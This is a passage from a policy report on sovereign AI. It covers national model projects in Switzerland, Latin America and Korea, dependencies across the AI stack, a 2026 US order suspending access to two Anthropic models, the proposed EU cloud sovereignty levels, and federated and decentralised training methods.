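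For other work, Apertus is still behind. On the project's own benchmark figures, the original 70-billion-parameter model is clearly worse than open-weight models of similar size at programming, mathematics and logic, although the Swiss AI Initiative's website, *Apertus*, describes the models as competitive with the top open models of their size. Artificialy finds version 1.5 weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. Liip hasn't used Apertus for any client because too much of its output goes beyond the sources it has been given.

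Some of the gap comes from the openness. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the national AI programme, told SWI swissinfo.ch that a truly open-source project probably can't use certain data, and that this hurts performance. Money also matters. Apertus already uses a considerable share of Switzerland's public computing capacity, and not everyone there thinks this is the best use of it. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

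### Building on someone else's weights

Latam-GPT, launched in February 2026, took the cheaper route. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads the project, backed by 65 institutions from 15 countries. The Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, the Inter-American Development Bank and the Chilean science ministry funded it. At the launch, which Chile's president attended, the organisers presented Latam-GPT as the first model developed by and for Latin America.

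In *What Does AI Sovereignty Mean for Latin America?* (2026), Levy Daniel finds that description misleading. The team further trained Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and used Amazon's cloud. Latam-GPT isn't yet a chatbot, so the team gathered more training data by building Copuchat, a public chat service that runs on an OpenAI model. CENIA disclosed the use of Llama and Amazon on its website but hardly mentioned them at the launch. As of May 2026, it hadn't released the datasets or explained who would fund the project from then on.

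CENIA says it wants a model that understands the region's dialects, history and culture, and isn't trying to compete with the leading companies. It could test whether it has succeeded by asking Latam-GPT and the unmodified Llama the same questions about Latin America. If Latam-GPT did no better, the project's most valuable product would be its collection of regional text, which others could use to train better models or as a source of documents for them.

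AI Singapore's SEA-LION project also adapts other developers' models to several South-East Asian languages. It has used several base models, including Apertus for one version. Teo says AI Singapore chose Apertus because it is one of the few truly open-source models, so researchers can see exactly what data went into it. When a base model is fully open, a second country can inspect its training data without paying for its own training run. This weakens the argument that each nation should train from scratch. Apertus's community manager knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred derived versions, which are better evidence of use than its four million downloads.

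A model can also be called national even if very little of its training was local. Gordon reports that in September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese company MiniMax.

### South Korea's contest and what counts as domestic

South Korea has tried to rule out this kind of borrowing. In June 2025, the government launched a contest to build large Korean models that reach about 95% of the performance of the world's best. It chose five teams from 15 candidates, and it supplies them with chips and eliminates the weakest in stages. Each of the three remaining teams gets six months of chips, worth about 40 billion won ($30 million), according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*.

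The rules required a model that the team had designed and pretrained itself, with no licensing problems over other companies' models. A foreign model with Korean fine-tuning didn't qualify. In January 2026, developers statistically compared model weights and noticed that the vision encoder in an entry from Naver, Korea's largest internet company, closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, as 김 reports in *네이버도 '독자 AI 사업' 자격 논란…"中 큐웬 비전 인코더 채택*. A vision encoder turns images into signals that the language model can process.

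Naver acknowledged the borrowing and said it had already disclosed it in a technical report, according to KBS World's *Naver Defends Move to Use Chinese Open Source in Multimodal AI Model*. It argued that companies everywhere reuse proven encoders and that it had developed the core of the model in-house. The science ministry eliminated Naver even though its model had scored well. In The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, a vice minister says a team may use open-source designs but must reset the weights and retrain them. Cho Kyung-hyun, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision regrettable, since much of AI's strength comes from combining components. Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University thought the important question was whether legal or proprietary limits could prevent independent use. Some observers suspected that the ministry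 would have been more lenient about an American component.

Outsiders can check compliance with the ministry's rule by comparing weights. But the rule measures where a component came from, while the government wanted to avoid the danger that a foreign supplier might raise its prices or withdraw its licence. Whether a team can replace the component is a better measure of that danger. Naver had said it could replace its encoder at any time, and *‘독파모 논란’ 中 큐웬 인코더 대체한 네이버…자체 개발로 韓 언어·맥락 이해* (곽, 2026) reports that it had finished its own by early March. The new encoder was trained on images paired with Korean text. It links a picture of a *hareubang*, a carved stone figure from Jeju island, directly to the Korean word, whereas global encoders had recognised only a stone statue.

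In the second round of the contest for the strongest national model, in August 2026, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgement and 25 for users' ratings. It eliminated the start-up Motif because of its lower usability scores, even though Motif 3 had the best benchmark result of any model from outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). This may still have been the right decision if the goal is a model that Korean firms and offices will actually use.

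By October, the ministry had concluded that the original plan was too small. The vice minister says in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* that the gap with the leading models has widened since Anthropic's Claude Mythos appeared in April. The contest will continue, with two finalists to be chosen in February 2027, but the government has also proposed a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) programme for frontier models. 조 (2026) reports in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편…프런티어 AI에 4.7조 출자 추진* that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. The data budget is more than a hundred times what Norway pays its newspapers each year.

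Most Korean developers start from foreign models. Of the 1,845 models they published on the sharing site Hugging Face between January and August 2026, 49.3% had a Chinese base, 35.9% an American one and 14.9% a Korean one (Lee, 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*). These figures count published models, not users, so one popular Korean service could have more users than hundreds of them combined. But they suggest that developers choose a base for its price and adaptability, and that a domestic origin isn't enough to persuade them.

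### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The route a community should choose depends partly on how good the free alternatives are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, combines many benchmarks into one index. In August 2026, the closed model Claude Opus 5 led the index with 63 points and Motif 3 scored 47, as 이 reports in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. Motif 3 ranked sixth among the world's open-weight models, so the best open-weight model was less than 16 points behind Claude Opus 5.

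The index also gives a rough estimate of the lag in months. GPT-5.2 led in January with 51 points, so if Artificial Analysis scored both models in the same way, Motif 3 still hadn't caught up with a closed model from at least seven months earlier. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is now a year old, and the lag may well differ between tasks.

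If Magnolfi's estimate of a two-year gap for the first Apertus is about right, Switzerland fell much further behind by training from scratch on unrestricted data than it would have by choosing open weights over a closed model. Korea's larger budgets have produced a smaller gap. In August, its government reported that the gap between the leading model and the best Korean one had fallen from 19 points to 16 since January. These figures need some care because the best Korean model was Motif 3, which the government eliminated on the same day.

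LG AI Research, one of the remaining teams, has since released K-EXAONE 2.5. LG reports that the model scored slightly higher than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on three of four tests of multi-step tasks, but lower than GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, on three of the four. LG measured these results itself, and the DeepSeek model is a light version, as 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*.

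### Do local data produce better local answers?

General benchmarks could be unfair to national models, which are supposed to be better at local subjects. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions in six languages. They took between 100 and 227 questions per country from sources such as citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams, and put them to each model five times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four countries.

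| Country | National model | Its score | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| France | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 |
| South Korea | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 |
| Thailand | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on its own country's questions. GPT-4o scored 95% on the Norwegian questions. French and Chinese models also did far better on them than Nordic-Llama3-8B, which a Swedish research centre built for the Nordic languages.

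Local data may still be useful despite these results. The Thai and Nordic models have only 8 billion parameters, and any model of that size would probably score below GPT-4o. Some of the questions also cover general mathematics and science. HyperClovaX beat Mistral-123B and Qwen2-72B on the Korean questions by about 15 points. This suggests that Korean data gave it an advantage over other models of its generation, although OpenAI's greater scale outweighed that advantage.

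These models are all old now, but newer Korean results are similar. LG's technical report on K-EXAONE 2.0, a model with 750 billion parameters, shows it scoring below DeepSeek and Qwen on a test of professional knowledge in Korean. LG has published no Korean-language benchmark for version 2.5. SK Telecom's model may do better, since the ministry praised its Korean.

Part of the difficulty is that a wrong answer can mean two things. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but handle the language badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two with roughly 80 models and 13 languages. They used questions that need local knowledge and questions that don't, and put both kinds to each model in English and in the local language. Their statistical model gives the chance of a correct answer as

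P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. They then calculated three gaps:

- The global gap is ability in the local language minus ability in English, on questions that need no local knowledge.
- The local gap is the same difference on questions about the local culture.
- The knowledge gap is the local gap minus the global gap. It shows how much the local language helps once general fluency is accounted for.

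The global gap averaged −0.79, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language. But the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. In Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least available text, the global gap averaged −1.22 and the local gap only −0.27, so the knowledge gap was +0.95. The models could evidently draw on local facts through the local language, but their poor command of it hid most of the benefit. A Telugu speaker would still get slightly better answers about Telugu culture by asking in English.

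The knowledge gap was also larger for models from the region concerned. Compared with other models, it was 0.70 higher for Chinese models in Chinese, 0.60 higher for models from the United Arab Emirates in Arabic and 0.30 higher for French models in French. A difference of 0.70 raises an even chance to about two in three. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to targeted regional training. However, the gap is between one model's results in two languages, so it doesn't show that an Emirati model has more facts about the Gulf than a frontier model does.

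This result is useful to a community with little money because the base model may mainly lack ordinary fluency in the community's language. Continued training on everyday text in that language could then let the model use knowledge it already has. The gain will vary with the starting point. In Norway, the benefit of extra text almost disappeared when the team built on Mistral's weights. The gain should be larger for languages that Mistral's developers had barely covered.

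There is less evidence about values, and it is less encouraging. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Naous and colleagues, who found that models trained only on Arabic text still showed Western biases. This may be because much of the Arabic text online is translated or discusses Western subjects. Training on local text doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect local values, so a community that wants its model to respect particular norms has to write them down and train for them.

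### Does a small country need its own model?

David Moinina Sengeh, chief minister of Sierra Leone, says in FII Institute's *The Future of AI Is Built, Not Owned* (2026) that his country need not invest billions in a national model, because global AI technology already produces local results in education, health care and energy. Joséphine Kant, who works in the British government's Sovereign AI unit, argues in the same article that countries should pursue leverage and stop trying to control everything. On this view, a government gains more from being a partner others need than from owning an inferior copy of what they have. Levy Daniel adds that people will probably choose the dominant models anyway, so a country with its own model may still be a consumer of foreign ones.

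Sengeh's argument about cost is strong, though "billions" is far more than most national projects have spent. The founder of Votee AI points out that governments are the most likely customers for such models and don't need the most powerful ones. He also gives the most common reply to Sengeh, that nobody should depend on a supplier who can turn the service off. Schools, hospitals and the police in Hong Kong all work in Cantonese, and he says AI that can't use it is nearly useless there.

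A government that fears being cut off has good reason to keep a copy of a capable model, but it can download open weights instead of training its own. It would still need machines to run them. The copy would also become outdated, and replacing it with a better one every year would depend on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to give their models away. Training from scratch protects against this only if the country can afford to do it repeatedly, which even South Korea has found difficult.

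There are better reasons to do some training at home. A language may have too few speakers for any foreign company to support it. A country also needs some people who have trained models, or its officials can't judge what suppliers tell them. Neither reason requires training a model from scratch. Most small countries would probably do best to adapt open weights to their language and use retrieval for laws, records and anything that somebody might later want to withdraw. If they want a base model whose data they can inspect, they could share one, as Singapore has done with Switzerland's.

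## What the owner of a model still depends on

A government with its own copy of a model can keep using it without the developer's permission. But running the model requires electricity, chips, a data centre, software and skilled people, and the government rarely controls all of them.

Suppose a health ministry in a small EU country has gathered its own medical texts, further trained an open-weight model on them, and runs the result on servers in Frankfurt rented from an American cloud company. Doctors across the country use the model to summarise patient records.

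The ministry legally owns its data and the changes it made to the weights, though the original developer's licence still covers the model as a whole. The ministry also sets most of the rules, including who may use the model and what it should refuse, within the limits of that licence and the cloud company's terms. The running copy is on the cloud company's machines, so the ministry doesn't possess it. The ministry shares the power to switch the model off with the cloud company, and indirectly with the US government, whose orders the company has to obey.

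A second copy at home would help a little. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap external drive. Running the model takes a server with several AI chips, though, so the backup protects the money spent on training but doesn't keep the service going.

### Who can refuse, charge more or look inside

| Layer | Who can refuse or switch off | Who can raise the price | Who can inspect | How soon doctors would notice |
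|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power company, grid operator | Power company, through the cloud bill | Nobody | Once backup power runs out |
| Chips | Chip maker, governments that control exports | Chip maker | Nobody, in normal use | After some years |
| Cloud hosting | Cloud company, its home government | Cloud company | Cloud company, authorities that can compel it | Within minutes |
| Base model | Developer, for new versions only | Developer, for new versions only | Nobody, if the ministry runs its own copy | When the model becomes outdated |
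| Software | Sellers of licensed tools | The same sellers | Sellers whose tools send back usage data | At the next renewal or security flaw |
| Staff | The employees | The employees, and anyone who outbids the ministry | Anyone with administrator access | Within weeks or months |

Energy is a small worry for this ministry. A server with eight recent AI chips draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, which a hospital's emergency generator can supply. Energy matters much more to a country that wants to train large models. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists slow permits, crowded grids, local opposition and, in dry regions, a shortage of cooling water among the main obstacles to new data centres.

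American companies design the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures them, South Korea supplies memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make the production equipment. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for advanced chips, including AI chips, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). If a supplier refuses to sell, the ministry's installed chips will keep working, but it may be unable to replace them or add more. Changing export rules also make planning hard. The US government introduced a new framework for AI chip exports in January 2025 and revoked it in May.

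Cloud hosting exposes the ministry most, because the cloud company can act at once and has access to the machines. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered.

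American law can still reach data stored on servers in Frankfurt. The US Cloud Act can oblige American companies to hand over data they host. *Cloud*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de, cites a University of Cologne legal opinion which says this includes data in EU data centres. Germany's interior ministry commissioned the opinion. A ministry that owns a model can encrypt its stored files and keep the keys, but the model can only process readable text. Some newer chips can also encrypt data in memory, which makes spying harder but still possible.

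The owner of a data centre may still depend on another company to run it. Under a 2024 partnership in the United Arab Emirates, the state-aligned company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, but Microsoft operates it, provides the cloud services and is responsible for compliance. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the country gained advanced computing at home but gave an American company many of the decisions about governance and security.

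The ministry depends less on the base model's developer, who can't recall the ministry's copy. Its dependence on software is less obvious. Most tools for running models are open source, but their developers have often tuned them to one make of chip, usually Nvidia's, so a ministry that switches to cheaper chips may have to rewrite and retest much of its system. That takes skilled staff, who are scarce and tend to go where the pay and computers are better. If the ministry's two best engineers leave, it still owns the weights but may have nobody who can update them safely.

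### The June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, a government switched off a commercial AI model that people around the world were using. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and only selected customers could use it. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals.

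The US order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) attributes the order to the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed this, and describes the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

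The reasons for the controls are less certain. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence and said that other public models could find the same software flaws. The government apparently never explained the controls, which the Commerce Department had lifted by the time Zafar (2026) reported on them on 1 July in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. Customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

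The interruption supports Mostaque's main concern and is much better evidence for it than his story about DALL-E and Ukraine. If the ministry's doctors had relied on Fable 5, their service would have stopped that evening. The interruption also affected people who had never used Anthropic's own products, because other companies had built the model into their tools. The ministry's own model would have kept working, since the order applied only to Anthropic's two models.

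Ownership would have protected the ministry much less if Washington had instead ordered cloud companies to stop serving foreign governments. The ministry's model would have gone down too, even though the ministry owned the weights. Its model also could not have replaced Fable 5 for the most difficult work. Anthropic itself owned the weights, had them on machines it could use and wrote the rules for its models, but it still had to obey the actual order. Owning a model at home can limit foreign governments' power over it, but the owner still has to obey its own government.

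Customers could also have prepared more cheaply by making their systems able to switch to Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. Their disruption would then have lasted an evening instead of three weeks. A tested second model protects against an order of this kind, but a ministry that also fears a wider American order needs its own server that can run its model.

### Why almost no country can own the whole stack

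In a study for two policy institutes, the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), Tanner and colleagues conclude that full self-sufficiency is "structurally infeasible for almost any country". They used public data on minerals, electricity, chip production, data centres, undersea cables, software projects and other parts of the stack to judge which countries lead in each layer. They then listed the risks at each layer and how a government might reduce them.

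The rankings are fairly rough, since they depend on the team's own judgement and one dataset, on data centres, dates from 2021. The study counts China as a leader in every layer, including chips, but credits it only with older generations of chips when listing who has leverage over manufacturing. A country can evidently lead in a layer and still need foreign suppliers for it. The study doesn't estimate what self-sufficiency would cost or how long a country would last if suppliers cut it off.

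No country is self-sufficient in AI, whatever its precise ranking. Self-sufficiency requires every essential layer, and no country makes the most advanced chips without foreign equipment, materials or factories. Even the United States relies on Taiwan to manufacture advanced chips and on imports for nearly all its critical minerals.

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government maps its dependencies by layer, reduces those it can, spreads the rest across several suppliers and allied countries, and insists on technical standards that let it move its systems. To decide where to start, it asks four questions about each layer:

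- Would a disruption here hold up the rest of the stack?
- Could the government improve its position within about three to five years?
- Do real alternatives exist, or does one company or country dominate?
- Where dependence is unavoidable, can contracts, extra suppliers or better technical design reduce the exposure?

For the health ministry, this would mean focusing on hosting rather than chip-making, because a hosting cut-off would stop the service immediately, European providers exist, and a move is possible within a year or two. The ministry could also write its software to run on more than one company's servers. The EU's Data Act already removes some of the obstacles to changing cloud provider.

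But extra suppliers help only if the same government order can't reach all of them. Using three American cloud companies protects the ministry if one goes bankrupt or raises its prices, but not against an order from the US government. The study acknowledges that contracts have limits under geopolitical stress. The term "interdependence" also makes the ministry's position sound stronger than it is. The Netherlands can bargain with its chip-making machines and South Korea with its memory chips, but a small country that only buys technology has little to withhold in return.

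Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutes, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips, funds Brookings. Both institutes say that donors don't influence their conclusions. The funding matters little for the finding about self-sufficiency, because anyone can check it against public facts about chip supply. The advice deserves more caution, because governments that keep their markets open and combine local systems with foreign ones will keep buying from these companies. Some of it goes against the donors' interests, though, including the warnings about depending on the dominant cloud providers and the advice to use several of them.

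### Nvidia as advocate and supplier

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, tells governments to own their national intelligence, and his company sells most of the chips they would need to do so. Critics accuse Nvidia of promoting independence from American AI services while making countries rely on an American chip maker. South Korea's proposed programme for frontier models, for example, would spend more than four-fifths of its budget on Nvidia's chips.

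Nvidia also has reason to want national programmes as customers, because governments have less bargaining power and fewer alternatives than its largest buyers, the American cloud companies. Those companies buy in enormous quantities and design some AI chips of their own. Governments mostly can't do either.

The best reply is that buying chips creates a very different kind of dependence from renting a model. An owner of chips can choose any open model, alter it, keep the data on the premises, and continue running the model for years after a dispute with the seller. By contrast, Fable 5's customers lost access to it in one evening. On this view, Huang has a commercial interest in the advice he gives, but the advice is still right.

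That reply is persuasive about sudden cut-offs. It is weaker on price and refusals to sell, because chips become outdated within several years and the owner must then go back to the same supplier under whatever export rules apply. It also doesn't show that a government needs as many chips as Nvidia would like to sell it. Tanner and colleagues warn that sovereign AI projects may leave governments with underused equipment, and that close partnerships with private companies can distort public priorities. They advise the EU to avoid relying on a single type of chip. Before ordering anything, a government should probably work with someone who doesn't sell chips to estimate how much computing its hospitals, schools and offices will use.

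### The EU's four levels of cloud sovereignty

On 3 June 2026, nine days before the cut-off, the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. The law would aim to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also make public bodies assess how much harm a foreign government or company could do through their cloud services, and then buy at a matching level of protection. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four levels:

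| Level | Main requirements | Can an American-owned provider qualify? | Expected share of public-sector use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider has a legal base in the EU, and keeps infrastructure and customer data there | Yes, unless its home country's law makes it report software flaws early | 70% |
| 2 | Staff also work in the EU; foreign owners can't read data or disrupt the service | Yes, if it can prove this | 20% |
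| 3 | No foreign control of the provider; staff are EU citizens | Only if the Commission makes an exception | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or of essential software | No | 1% |

*Cloud* and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* report the shares as the Commission's estimates. On these estimates, most public bodies could stay with their American providers. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* makes the same point and adds that higher levels may apply in sectors including health, energy and banking.

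The imagined ministry's servers in Frankfurt would probably meet level 1, but that level would do nothing to stop an order like the one in June. Level 2 addresses that danger by requiring the provider to prevent a foreign owner from disrupting the service or making it enforce foreign sanctions. The provider must also block remote features that could disable software and have a plan for replacing foreign software if its supply stops. These requirements are sensible, but an auditor can't easily prove in advance that a European subsidiary would defy its American parent. Level 3 avoids the problem by excluding foreign owners, unless the Commission makes an exception.

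All four levels leave out hardware, and the EU is dealing with chip supply in a separate proposal. A provider could therefore reach level 4 using only Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. Leaving hardware out may be reasonable, since a rule against foreign chips would leave Europe with hardly any AI computing, but a "sovereign" cloud could still be unable to replace its machines.

Several companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). The European Pirate Party objects that it doesn't restrict who may build the new data centres, so it could strengthen the large American companies. The two members of the European Parliament leading work on the law fear "sovereignty washing", in which a provider gets a label that means little, and want common standards and accredited auditors.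 One of them, Reinier van Lanschot, warned that critical European systems run on foreign technology and that "someone else can switch it off", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

Their draft report, published in mid-November 2026, isn't yet Parliament's position. It would extend the assessments to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy, according to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*. The member states are also still negotiating. After ministers met on 1 December, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, welcomed their progress but said they still had to work together on clear and balanced rules, Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) reports. Parliament and the member states both have to approve the law, and the target for adoption is late 2027.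 Until then, the ministry would have to negotiate such protections in its own cloud contract.

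## How many parties can train and run AI together

Communities that can't each afford a good model could train one together. They might keep their data at home and share only the results of training, spread the computing over many sites, split the model among members, or build separate parts that fit together. All of these methods work, at least on a modest scale. But somebody usually holds a power the other members lack, such as merging everyone's work or deciding who may join.

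### Federated learning

In federated learning, the data stay with the members. A coordinator sends every member a copy of the current model. Each member trains its copy for a while on its own data and sends back the changed weights. The coordinator averages these into the next version, and the round starts again. The average usually gives more influence to members with more data:

w(next) = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

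Here w_k is the weight that member k sends back, n_k is the amount of data it trained on, and n is the total for all members.

Take the imagined thousand hours of Northern Sámi speech. Suppose the broadcasters hold 600 hours, the university 300 and the families 100, and none of them will hand over recordings. They train a speech recogniser together, and one of its weights starts at 0.50. The first round might go like this:

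| Member | Share of the data | Weight sent back | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| University | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Families | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| New shared weight | | | 0.57 |

The coordinator does the same for all the other weights. The families' recordings pulled this weight up sharply, perhaps because they contain a dialect that nobody else recorded, but the result is still close to the broadcasters' value. If each member counted equally, the result would be 0.63, so the choice of formula also determines how much influence each member has.

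*Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026) raises a problem for groups of artists who train a model together. An ordinary federated system would average away the differences between twenty studios as noise, although those differences may be why the studios want to work together. Engineers have mostly designed such systems for thousands or millions of anonymous devices, and it is an open question whether the same methods can preserve what is distinctive about a few known members.

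Even when members keep their data at home, the updates they share can reveal something about it. Members can encrypt the updates or add noise to protect privacy, but this somewhat slows training or lowers the model's quality. Few developers have used the method for language models, because constant synchronisation is expensive and the results have tended to be worse than with pooled data.

In federated learning, the coordinator holds the decisive power because it merges the updates and can keep the resulting model. For example, people's phones do some of the training for Google's Gboard keyboard, but Google owns the model. Perry and colleagues contrast this with the federated social web, where each community runs its own server and chooses which others to connect to. That arrangement gives members much more say than federated learning does.

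Perry and colleagues distinguish three layers to identify where artists have a say. *Storage* covers where the work is kept and who can access it. *Circulation* covers attribution, licences, payment and the right to withdraw. *Learning* covers who may train a model and who governs it afterwards. They find that artists' organisations have established control over storage and circulation, but at the learning layer contributors can usually only consent to training.

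One example is the TRANSFER Data Trust, a cooperative that artists formed when their gallery closed in 2023. Each studio keeps its own archive, and the members vote every quarter on who looks after the system. They can withdraw work from the archive but have no equivalent way to withdraw it from a model. In another project, fifteen British choirs recorded a dataset for the Serpentine gallery in London and agreed to its use in training, but they don't decide who may adapt the resulting model or what happens to it after the exhibition.

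These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. Still, the members of a federated project could largely avoid it by agreeing, before training starts, that each of them receives every version of the model. A member who fell out with the coordinator could then leave with a working copy.

### Training across distant sites

In a data centre, chips exchange their results after every batch of text. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters in this way at typical upload speeds would take about 5,000 years.

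DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, reduces the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own portion of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, perhaps 100 or 500.
3. The sites calculate how far their weights have moved and average these movements.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared weights. It also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, so a direction that keeps recurring has more effect.
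5. Every site takes the new weights and starts again.

This is close to federated learning, apart from the more elaborate fourth step. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send about one five-hundredth as much data, and the model is only slightly worse. Quality falls as more sites join. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers quality about as much as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a central one to produce an equally good model.

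Later versions need less bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the weights at a time while training continues. SparseLoCo sends only the largest changes, rounds them coarsely and saves the remainder for a later round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses a central "syncer" that combines updates once enough sites have sent them, so one broken site can't hold up the rest. In simulations with 2.4 million occasionally failing chips, splitting the chips into sixteen groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40% to 86%. The real experiments used thousands of chips.

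Google can train a model across several data centres without sharing control with anyone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a run over their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would be distributed in the engineering sense, but one firm could own all the sites and the software that merges their work.

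### Splitting the model so that nobody has all of it

With DiLoCo, every site needs enough memory for the whole model, which excludes most home computers. The alternative is to split the model's layers into consecutive stages and put each stage on a different machine. The first machine runs its layers and sends the output to the second, and so on until the last machine produces the next token.

BigScience's *Petals* lets volunteers run large models this way. A user loads part of a model, and other people's machines serve the rest. Petals produces up to six tokens a second with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and up to four with Falcon 180B, which is fast enough for a chat but slow for long documents. It needs enough volunteers to stay online. Their machines handle data computed from the user's text, so a hospital shouldn't use a public network like this for patient records.

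Training is harder because signals have to travel in both directions and machines keep dropping out. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this by Pluralis Research, a company that develops shared training. The system compresses the signals between stages about a hundredfold and keeps several copies of each stage on different machines. Light "trainer" programs send each batch through whichever machines are available. In a public run, 330 volunteer nodes, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run achieved 63% as much training as a data centre would have with the same computing power.

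A patient attacker could still assemble the full model by leaving and rejoining under new names until it had copied every stage. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), also from Pluralis, prevents this by continually changing the weights without changing what the model does. Suppose the first half of a tiny model multiplies its input by 3 and the second half multiplies by 2, so the whole model multiplies by 6. The machines holding the two halves agree on a random number, say 5. The first multiplies its weight by 5 and the second divides its weight by 5, giving 15 and 0.4. The whole model still multiplies by 6, but an attacker who combines the old 3 with the new 0.4 gets a model that multiplies by 1.2.

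The real system does this with random matrices, which the machines then delete. Long and colleagues tested it on two small models, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes, the models' predictions were practically the same, and a change every 30 seconds made responses 3% slower. Turning mismatched pieces back into a working model took at least 60% as much text as training one from scratch.

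The protection works only if no attacker controls much of the network. In the team's formula, the chance of collecting a matching set depends on the attacker's share of the machines raised to the power of the number of stages. With seven stages, as in Pluralis-8B, doubling that share makes success about 128 times as likely. A government or cloud company that supplied much of the computing could be a serious threat.

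Long and colleagues keep the model inside the network for commercial reasons, since nobody would pay for a model that anyone could copy. The network charges for access and shares the revenue among contributors. A community that helped to train the model therefore can't leave with a copy if it disagrees with the others. In terms of the four powers of ownership, the community may have a share of the title but has no useful possession of the model.

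Pluralis also has more power than the claim that "no single party ever possesses the full weights" suggests. A single gatekeeper, the Authorizer, admits every machine, checks its software and assigns it to a stage. Services that Pluralis hosts save checkpoints, or copies of the weights at a given moment. If those checkpoints cover all seven stages, Pluralis could assemble the full model itself.

### How large the shared runs have been

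The table compares four shared training runs with Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimated took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The figures for the shared runs come from the rule C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of training operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Who took part | Grok 4 used this many times as much compute |
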